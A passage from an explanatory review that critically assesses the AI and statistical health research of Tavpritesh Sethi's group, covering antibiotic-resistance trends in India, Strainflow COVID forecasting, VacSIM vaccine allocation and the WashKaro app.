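| *E. coli* | Imipenem | 24.2% | +0.22 | +16 |
| *E. coli* | Meropenem | 22.1% | +0.15 | +11 |
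| *E. coli* | Cefotaxime | 79.0% | −0.17 | −12 |
| *Klebsiella* | Imipenem | 53.1% | +0.24 | +17 |
| *Klebsiella* | Meropenem | 58.9% | +0.17 | +12 |
| *Klebsiella* | Ertapenem | 61.0% | −0.09 | −6 |
| *Acinetobacter* | Imipenem | 74.7% | +0.21 | +15 |
| *Acinetobacter* | Meropenem | 71.7% | +0.43 | +31 |

Imipenem, meropenem and ertapenem are all carbapenems. The overall rise is believable, and *Carbapenem Resistance in India*, a review of 75 studies from 2019 to 2024, also found an increase. Some hospitals in that review reported carbapenem resistance in *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and related bacteria rising from about 10% in the late 2000s to 50–60% by 2023–24.

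The exception is ertapenem in *Klebsiella*, where resistance fell while resistance to two closely related drugs rose. Changes in testing may explain part of this, since the laboratories tested 93% of *Klebsiella* samples against meropenem but only 72% against ertapenem. The resistance levels are probably higher than in India as a whole, because referral hospitals receive patients whose earlier treatment has failed.

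Kaur and colleagues also compared infections that patients caught in hospital with those they caught outside. Carbapenem resistance in *Klebsiella* and *Acinetobacter* tended to change first in hospital infections and then in community ones. This is plausible because patients can carry resistant bacteria home. But the team could classify only about a quarter of the samples, 12,079 as hospital infections and 8,786 as community ones. The community group averages 122 samples a month across all bacteria and all 21 hospitals. If *Acinetobacter* had its usual share of these, its monthly resistance rate would come from about 18 samples and could swing by 20 percentage points by chance.

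### Cefotaxime as an early warning

The most striking claim in the study is that cefotaxime resistance in *E. coli* gives 9 to 10 months' warning of resistance to imipenem and meropenem. It comes from a lead-lag test. The team first calculated the share of samples resistant to each drug in each month. Any two rates that both rise steadily will look related at every delay, so the team removed the trends where necessary by using the change from one month to the next. It then shifted one series against the other by 0 to 15 months and calculated the correlation each time:

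r(k) = correlation between xₜ and yₜ₊ₖ

Here x is the change in cefotaxime resistance, y is the change in carbapenem resistance, and k is the delay in months. If r is highest at k = 9, cefotaxime resistance "leads" carbapenem resistance by nine months.

One plausible mechanism is that doctors turn to carbapenems when cefotaxime fails, and heavier use favours bacteria that resist them. Kaur and colleagues also suggest that cefotaxime may select for carbapenem resistance directly if the genes for resistance to the two drugs are passed on together. They had no data on antibiotic use and assumed that it stayed stable from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

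Chance could also produce the result. If two series are unrelated and each of the 16 delays has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 56%. The seven drugs reported for *E. coli* form 21 pairs, which makes 336 tests even if each pair is tested in only one direction. If none of the series were related, about 17 of those tests would still give false positives. The team reported no correction for multiple testing.

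Seasonal variation could also explain the result. If both rates follow a yearly cycle, a lead of nine or ten months looks the same as a lag of two or three, so carbapenem resistance could be changing first. Analyzing month-to-month changes removes a steady trend but not a yearly cycle, and the published method for this test includes no seasonal adjustment.

Even if the link is real, it would be hard to use. In The Hindu's *Harnessing AI to generate patterns of antibiotic resistance in real time*, Sethi said that when resistance to one antibiotic rises, resistance to a paired one is likely to rise some months later. But over these six years, cefotaxime resistance in *E. coli* fell by about 12 points nationally while carbapenem resistance rose by 11 to 16. A health official waiting for cefotaxime resistance to rise would have missed the increase in carbapenem resistance. The indicator also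 differs between bacteria. In *Klebsiella*, it was resistance to ciprofloxacin and piperacillin-tazobactam, with a lead of no more than a month.

A stronger test would choose the delay using data up to 2020 and then forecast carbapenem resistance in 2021 and 2022. Cefotaxime data would be useful only if they improved on a forecast based on past carbapenem resistance alone.

The group ran a similar analysis of urinary infections from 2017 to 2021. Kamini Walia, who runs the ICMR's resistance programme, was a co-author. Kaur and colleagues report similar patterns for carbapenems in these infections. The samples came from the same surveillance network, so the agreement is weaker support than a match in other hospitals would be.

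### Comparing states and hospitals

Kaur and colleagues also used wiseR, averaging 301 resampled networks, to look for links between resistance and each state's progress on the United Nations' development goals. In *Klebsiella*, imipenem resistance was 59% in states with the lowest scores for health, 40% in the middle group and 36% in the next group up. The team said that the link does not establish a cause.

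The evidence is weaker than the number of samples suggests. Every patient in a state has the same health score, and the 21 hospitals were in 14 states and territories, so many states had only one hospital in the data. A serious outbreak at one hospital could change the result. The team also scored its networks with the Akaike criterion, although the wiseR tutorial recommends the Bayesian information criterion. For a dataset of this size, the Bayesian criterion penalises complexity nearly five times as heavily, so it would have kept fewer weak arrows.

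The study also introduced a scorecard that sorts hospitals into four groups by whether their starting level of resistance and its rate of increase are above or below the national average. Hospitals that started high tended to have slower increases, which the team read as a sign of efforts to contain resistance. This pattern can appear without any such effort. If a hospital's measured resistance is high by chance in the first few months, the fitted line starts too high and rises too slowly. Resistance also has little room to increase in a hospital where 90% of infections are already resistant.

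TavLab's *AMROrbit* develops this idea into a moving chart for hospitals or whole countries. One axis shows the level of resistance and the other shows how fast it is changing, with lines marking the global median of each. The path each hospital or country traces over time is its "orbit". Suppose the median level is 30% and the median rate of change is a rise of 0.2 percentage points a month. A hospital at 40% and rising by 0.1 has a high level but is worsening more slowly than most, while one at 20% and rising by 0.5 has a low level but needs attention soon. The comparison is relative, so half the hospitals will be below the median level even if resistance is increasing in all of them.

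AMROrbit won an Innovation Award in the 2024 AMR Surveillance Data Challenge run by Vivli, a data-sharing organisation. A team from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine received the same award (Vivli, *News & Events*). Gupta (2024), an IIIT Delhi student, applied the scorecards to AIIMS records in *AMROrbit scorecards for AIIMS dataset*.

### AMRSense and the Trinity Challenge

Hospital records miss people who buy antibiotics at a pharmacy or never reach a large hospital. AMRSense, which Sethi's group runs with the ICMR, the health non-profit CHRI-PATH and the online pharmacy Tata 1mg, is meant to fill this gap. The team planned to train community health workers in two Indian states and give them AI-assisted tools for recording data. It would then combine the workers' records with figures on antibiotic sales, consumption and resistance to make predictions.

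In 2024 AMRSense won joint second prize in a competition run by the Trinity Challenge, a charity that funds data projects on health threats. The charity's page lists the award as "£600,000 each" for AMRSense and the other joint winner, OASIS. With the other two prizes, of £1 million and £500,000, that makes £2.7 million, the total given in the charity's *Eighteen Months In* (2026). The four winners came from 285 applications in 57 countries.

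When The Hindu earlier described AMRSense as deployed, it was referring to the analysis of routine hospital data. The community part took longer. According to The Trinity Challenge, by June 2026 the team had regulatory clearance and was introducing the system to 230 workers at 40 city health centres in Bengaluru. The workers are ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), local women who link households to India's public health service. The Trinity Challenge's update reports no effect yet on antibiotic use or resistance.

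### Analysing hospital data without sharing it

Sethi also has funding for a surveillance platform that would cover public and private hospitals. Grand Challenges' *Federated AI for Open-Source Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR) Surveillance in India* describes a plan to extract resistance data and antibiotic prescribing patterns every week from AIIMS and Max Healthcare, a private hospital chain.

In a federated analysis, patient records stay in each hospital and only the results of calculations leave. If one hospital reports 120 resistant infections out of 200 and another reports 90 out of 300, the combined rate is 210 out of 500, or 42%. Neither has to reveal anything about a single patient. The usual way to train a prediction model is similar. A central server sends each hospital the same model, each hospital adjusts the model's weights using its own records, and the server averages the results:

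new weights = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

where wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, nₖ is its number of records and n is the total. The server then sends out the averaged model and the process repeats. For this to work, the hospitals must record drugs, bacteria and test results in the same way.

Grand Challenges describes the plan but reports no results. If the platform works, its prescribing data would fill the main gap in the national study by letting researchers check whether carbapenem use rises after cefotaxime resistance increases and before carbapenem resistance does.

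## Tools for epidemics, health information and local clinics

Sethi's group has also used Bayesian networks, the method behind its antibiotic work, to study population health. During the Stanford visit, Sethi, Mittal and colleagues looked for ways to narrow the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor Americans (*Learning to Address Health Inequality in the United States*, 2018). They used figures for 1,559 counties from the Health Inequality Project, which had combined 1.4 billion tax records with data on deaths, health care, habits, schooling and local economies. They sorted each factor into three levels, averaged 1,001 resampled networks and used the result to compare possible actions.

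The share of residents born abroad was the only factor linked directly to the gap. The chance that the richest quarter of men had a life expectancy more than nine years longer than the poorest quarter was 41% in counties with the lowest share and 3% in those with the highest. Women's average life expectancy was most closely linked to preventive care. The chance that it exceeded 85 years was 13% in counties with the worst care and 56% in those with the best. The paper describes this as a person's chance of living past 85, but it is the chance that a county's average exceeds 85.

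The team then compared three preventive services and recommended annual tests of blood fats (lipids) for people with diabetes. The program gave each combination of services a payoff, with higher numbers meaning a better chance of long average lives for women. With all three services in their highest band, the payoff was 0.52. The table gives the payoff when one service drops and the other two stay at the top:

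| Service that drops | To the middle band | To the lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| Lipid tests (diabetes) | 0.48 | 0.08 or less |
| Eye examinations (diabetes) | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Mammograms | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Sethi and colleagues chose lipid tests because the lowest band of testing never appeared among the ten best combinations. This is a reason to avoid very low testing rates. But for a county already in the middle band, moving to the top band adds only 0.04 for lipid tests, compared with 0.12 for mammograms, so the same results favour mammograms there.

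All of this assumes that the links are causal. Sethi and colleagues state that observational data cannot support causal conclusions, yet they call a causal reading of the immigration result "reasonable". They argue that immigrants are unlikely to choose counties for a small longevity gap, but this rules out only the possibility that longer lives attract immigrants. Thriving cities may attract immigrants and also offer poorer residents better services, or the immigrants may be poor but healthy, which would raise the average for low earners. Likewise, a county that tests most of its diabetic patients probably has good clinics in general, so more lipid tests alone might change little.

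Officials can use county data to see where life expectancy is low and to get ideas for what to try. To support a specific policy, researchers would need to follow counties that changed their services and compare them with similar counties that did not.

The paper also warns that AI could widen health inequality if only some people have access to AI-driven services, and that opaque models could spread human biases. The study didn't test either concern, since the county data contained nothing about AI. The team responded by using a model that people can inspect and publishing it as a web application.

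### Strainflow: reading virus genomes as text

During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world uploaded millions of coronavirus genomes to a shared database, GISAID. Nagpal, Pal and colleagues tried to forecast cases from these genomes in *Genomic Surveillance of COVID-19 Variants With Language Models and Machine Learning* (2022). Their system, Strainflow, analyzes the gene for the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Genes are written in four chemical letters, and each group of three, a *codon*, specifies one building block of a protein or marks the protein's end. Strainflow treats the gene as a document and its codons as words.

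1. A program called word2vec learned to predict which codons occur within 20 places of each other. In the process it gave every codon a list of 36 numbers, so that codons found in similar surroundings got similar numbers.
2. The team averaged these lists over all the codons in a gene, which gave each virus 36 numbers of its own.
3. For each country and month, the team measured how irregular each of the 36 numbers was across the viruses collected.
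4. A random forest used the most informative of these measures, along with the country's name, to predict new cases two months later.

The measure of irregularity is called sample entropy. It looks for short runs of values that match and checks whether they still match when each run is one value longer:

sample entropy ≈ ln(matches between short runs ÷ matches between longer runs)

If 100 pairs of runs match and 90 still match after the next value, the entropy is about 0.11. If only 50 still match, it is 0.69. Nagpal and colleagues proposed that entropy rises while new mutations are arising in the virus, before a successful variant spreads and causes a surge.

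The method discards a lot of information because an average depends only on how many times each codon occurs. The team acknowledges that the same codon change at two different places in the gene therefore has the same effect on the average. Sample entropy was designed for readings in time order, such as heartbeats, but viruses collected on the same day have no natural order, so listing them differently could change the result.

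### What Strainflow predicted in advance

The paper's abstract describes Strainflow as "trained and validated" on 0.9 million sequences. The team trained word2vec on about 0.31 million of them and only ran the finished word model on the other 0.6 million. The case model had far less training data, with one data point per country per month. The team fitted it to genome data up to February 2021, checked it on data from March and April, and froze it in June.

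In that check the model explained 73% of the variation in cases. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's inputs included each country's name, so it could score well just by learning that the United States has more cases than Japan. The team also appears to have chosen the most informative measures using data that included the check months. The correlations between predicted and actual cases, such as 0.97 for the United States and 0.91 for India, have a similar problem. Their published p-values imply 14 months of data per country, which matches the 12 months used for fitting plus the two used for checking, so most of each correlation would reflect data already used to fit the model.

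The prospective test ran from July to December 2021. The abstract reports that Strainflow captured the rise in cases two months before the Delta and Omicron surges in most countries. That claim combines evidence of different kinds:

| Event | Timing | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delta peak in India, May 2021 | Before the freeze | Pattern found looking back |
| Rise in the US and Japan, fall in India, July–August 2021 | After the freeze | Forecast |
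| Omicron wave in India, winter 2021–22 | After the freeze, but with a newer model from November | Forecast, partly from a replacement model |

The forecasts for July and August are the best evidence for Strainflow, because all three correctly predicted whether cases would rise or fall. India's forecast was easy because cases there were already falling in June, but the rises in the United States and Japan were harder to foresee. The main results don't include a comparison with a simple forecast from recent case numbers, so it isn't clear how much the genome data improved the predictions.

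The Omicron claim is much weaker. According to Nagpal and colleagues, the model signalled a surge in India as early as the start of November 2021. But scientists in southern Africa first reported Omicron in late November, and India confirmed its first cases in December. Indian genomes from October could not have carried signs of a variant that had not reached the country. The model may have responded to changes within Delta and been right by luck. The team also used a different random forest from November onward, although it says that both versions gave similar trends for most countries.

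The two-month lead is also shorter in practice. A forecast for July needs all of May's genomes, so it can't be ready before the start of June, and laboratories often take weeks to upload their sequences. Nagpal and colleagues recommend using Strainflow to spot dangerous trends, not to predict case numbers. They planned to extend it from the spike gene to the whole genome. Another team had posted whole-genome language models, called GenSLMs, by October 2022, according to the reference list of *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024).

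### VacSIM and the work with Ponnurangam Kumaraguru

Sethi wrote many of his COVID-19 papers with Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a computer scientist then at IIIT Delhi. Their joint projects, listed in TavLab's *Prof. Tavpritesh Sethi*, include COVision, a dashboard on which users could change an epidemic model's assumptions, such as the strength of a lockdown, and CovidNLP, which summarised research papers. The two also helped to measure mask-wearing in 2.04 million social media images from six American cities. In a separate set of images from Black Lives Matter protests, only 35% of the masked faces had a fit score above 80%. A plan from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser names Sethi as lead investigator of a shared data platform for infectious diseases and Kumaraguru as a co-investigator.

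Their most ambitious joint project, *VacSIM* (Awasthi, Guliani and colleagues, 2020), used reinforcement learning to distribute scarce vaccines. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually learns which ones score well. The program had to divide a million doses among Assam, Delhi, Jharkhand, Maharashtra and Nagaland, using each state's population, number of people over 50, hospital capacity and projected epidemic. The team trained two learning methods on projections for 1–26 December 2020. A faster program, called a "contextual bandit", then learned from their choices and set the final shares.

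The score for each state was

reward = 100 × exp(−(A − S)² ÷ 0.0001),

where A is the state's share of the vaccine and S its share of the people still susceptible to infection. The reward is 100 when the two shares are equal. It falls to 37 if they differ by one percentage point and to about 2 if they differ by two.

This formula gives away the answer. The best policy is to give each state vaccine in proportion to its susceptible people, which anyone could work out by division. The model counted everyone without a recorded infection as susceptible, which in December 2020 was nearly the whole population. The program's shares are therefore almost the same as the states' shares of population in the 2011 census:

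| State | Share of population | VacSIM's share of vaccine (eight runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Assam | 16.0% | 15.5–16.2% |
| Delhi | 8.6% | 7.9–8.3% |
| Jharkhand | 16.9% | 16.9–17.7% |
| Maharashtra | 57.5% | 57.4–58.5% |
| Nagaland | 1.0% | 0.5–1.4% |

Awasthi and colleagues took Maharashtra's large share as a sign that the program had identified the most vulnerable state. Maharashtra also has more people than the other four states combined, which may help explain its share.

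VacSIM's reported benefit comes entirely from simulation. The team fed its vaccine shares into a standard epidemic model and compared the results over the next 45 days with those of a "naive" policy, which gave each state vaccine in proportion to its infections. The simulation assumed that the vaccine worked for everyone who received it. Across the eight runs, VacSIM prevented between 4,698 and 9,039 more infections than the naive policy, averaging about 6,500.

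Even as a simulation result, the number looks unreliable. Two of the runs sent all but about 6,300 of the million doses to the same states, yet the number of infections prevented fell from 8,845 in one to 5,103 in the other. Moving so few doses seems unlikely to make that much difference in 45 days.

For their other check, Awasthi and colleagues used a Bayesian network and forbade any arrow pointing to vaccine share. The network produced an arrow from vaccine share to the number of susceptible people, and the team read this as confirmation that the simulation preserved cause and effect. But the program had set vaccine share according to how many people were susceptible, so the check excluded the direction the program had used. The team presents real-world use as a future goal.

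### WashKaro: from hand-washing to tuberculosis

WashKaro is a free Android app that Sethi and Kumaraguru's team released early in the pandemic to counter false health information. The name joins WASH (water, sanitation and hygiene) to the Hindi word for "do". *A Machine Learning Application for Raising WASH Awareness* (Pandey, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) describes an app that paired daily news with guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and read it aloud in Hindi. It also had a symptom checker, hand-washing reminders and a chatbot called Satya, or "truth".

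To match news with guidance, the software has to recognise texts on the same subject even when they use different words. In *A Cross-lingual Natural Language Processing Framework for Infodemic Management*, Pal, Pandey and colleagues (2020) tested 36 ways of doing this on articles from a Hindi newspaper. Google's software translated each article into English, and in the best version another program picked out its main sentences. Word2vec then turned the words into lists of numbers, as it did with codons in Strainflow. The software calculated how far the words of one text would have to move to become the words of the other, and counted a short distance as a match.

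Eight people labelled 1,000 random pairs of articles and guidelines as relevant or irrelevant. The best version found 32% of the relevant pairs and wrongly accepted 12.5% of the irrelevant ones, so about 73% of the pairs it accepted in the test set were relevant, compared with 52% of pairs picked at random. The true figure is probably a little lower than 73%, because the team chose the best version by its score on that same test set.

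The labels were unreliable. The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.235, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the two labels were about equally common, this implies that any two annotators agreed on roughly 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They also judged more than half of the random pairs relevant, so their standard for relevance was loose.

Pandey and colleagues report that the app had 5,026 downloads and 1,545 active users. On 15 March 2020, users rated 18 matches relevant and 18 irrelevant. By 25 March the counts were 173 and 69, raising the relevant share from 50% to 71%. The team credits the app's learning from feedback, but different users or different news could also explain the change. The ratings don't show whether anyone stopped believing a false claim or washed their hands more often.

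In the survey, women made up 33% of the app's Hindi users and 11% of its English users. Their share was three times as high in Hindi, but men were the majority in both languages. The abstract overstates the app's reach among women when it reports that 3.4 times as many women as men used the app in Hindi. The symptom checker classed 276 of 3,567 respondents as suspected cases, but the team had no test results to check this against.

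The study ended early because Google removed apps with COVID-19 information from its store under new rules. The team rebuilt WashKaro for tuberculosis, with patients' success stories, a quiz, corrections of common myths and a new chatbot. TavLab still lists this version but gives no figures for its use or accuracy.

### Mohalla Clinics and ChikitsaChakra

Sethi's work in primary care is at an earlier stage, or at least less documented. While he was still an assistant professor, IIIT Delhi agreed to work with the LEHS|WISH Foundation, a health non-profit, on student internships and doctoral research in digital health, according to India Education Diary.

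Sethi has also worked on software to support decisions in Delhi's Mohalla Clinics, free neighbourhood clinics that the city government launched in 2015. His IIIT-Delhi profile describes the project in one sentence, as AI-based and "WHO Alliance-sponsored". The sponsor is probably the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a partnership hosted by the WHO. As of 2026, his group appears to have published no design, timetable or results, so it isn't clear whether the software would help doctors treat patients or officials run the clinics.

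Media India Group's *Delhi’s Mohalla Clinics in crisis* (2025) reported 546 mohalla clinics in February 2025 and described closures and shortages of staff and medicines as a new party took over the city government.

A second tool, ChikitsaChakra, deals more directly with the supply of medicines. Sethi built it for primary health centres with Aditya Kumar, Pradeep Singh and Jasmine Kaur, who led the national study of antibiotic resistance. TavLab's public web page, *ChikitsaChakra*, lets users choose a medicine and a forecasting model, then shows either a prediction or past data. Such forecasts could help a health centre order enough stock without letting it expire. As of March 2026, the page listed no sponsor, participating health centre or measure of accuracy. The forecasts could be tested against ordering the same amount as last month, but it would be more useful to test whether centres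 that use the tool run out of medicines less often.
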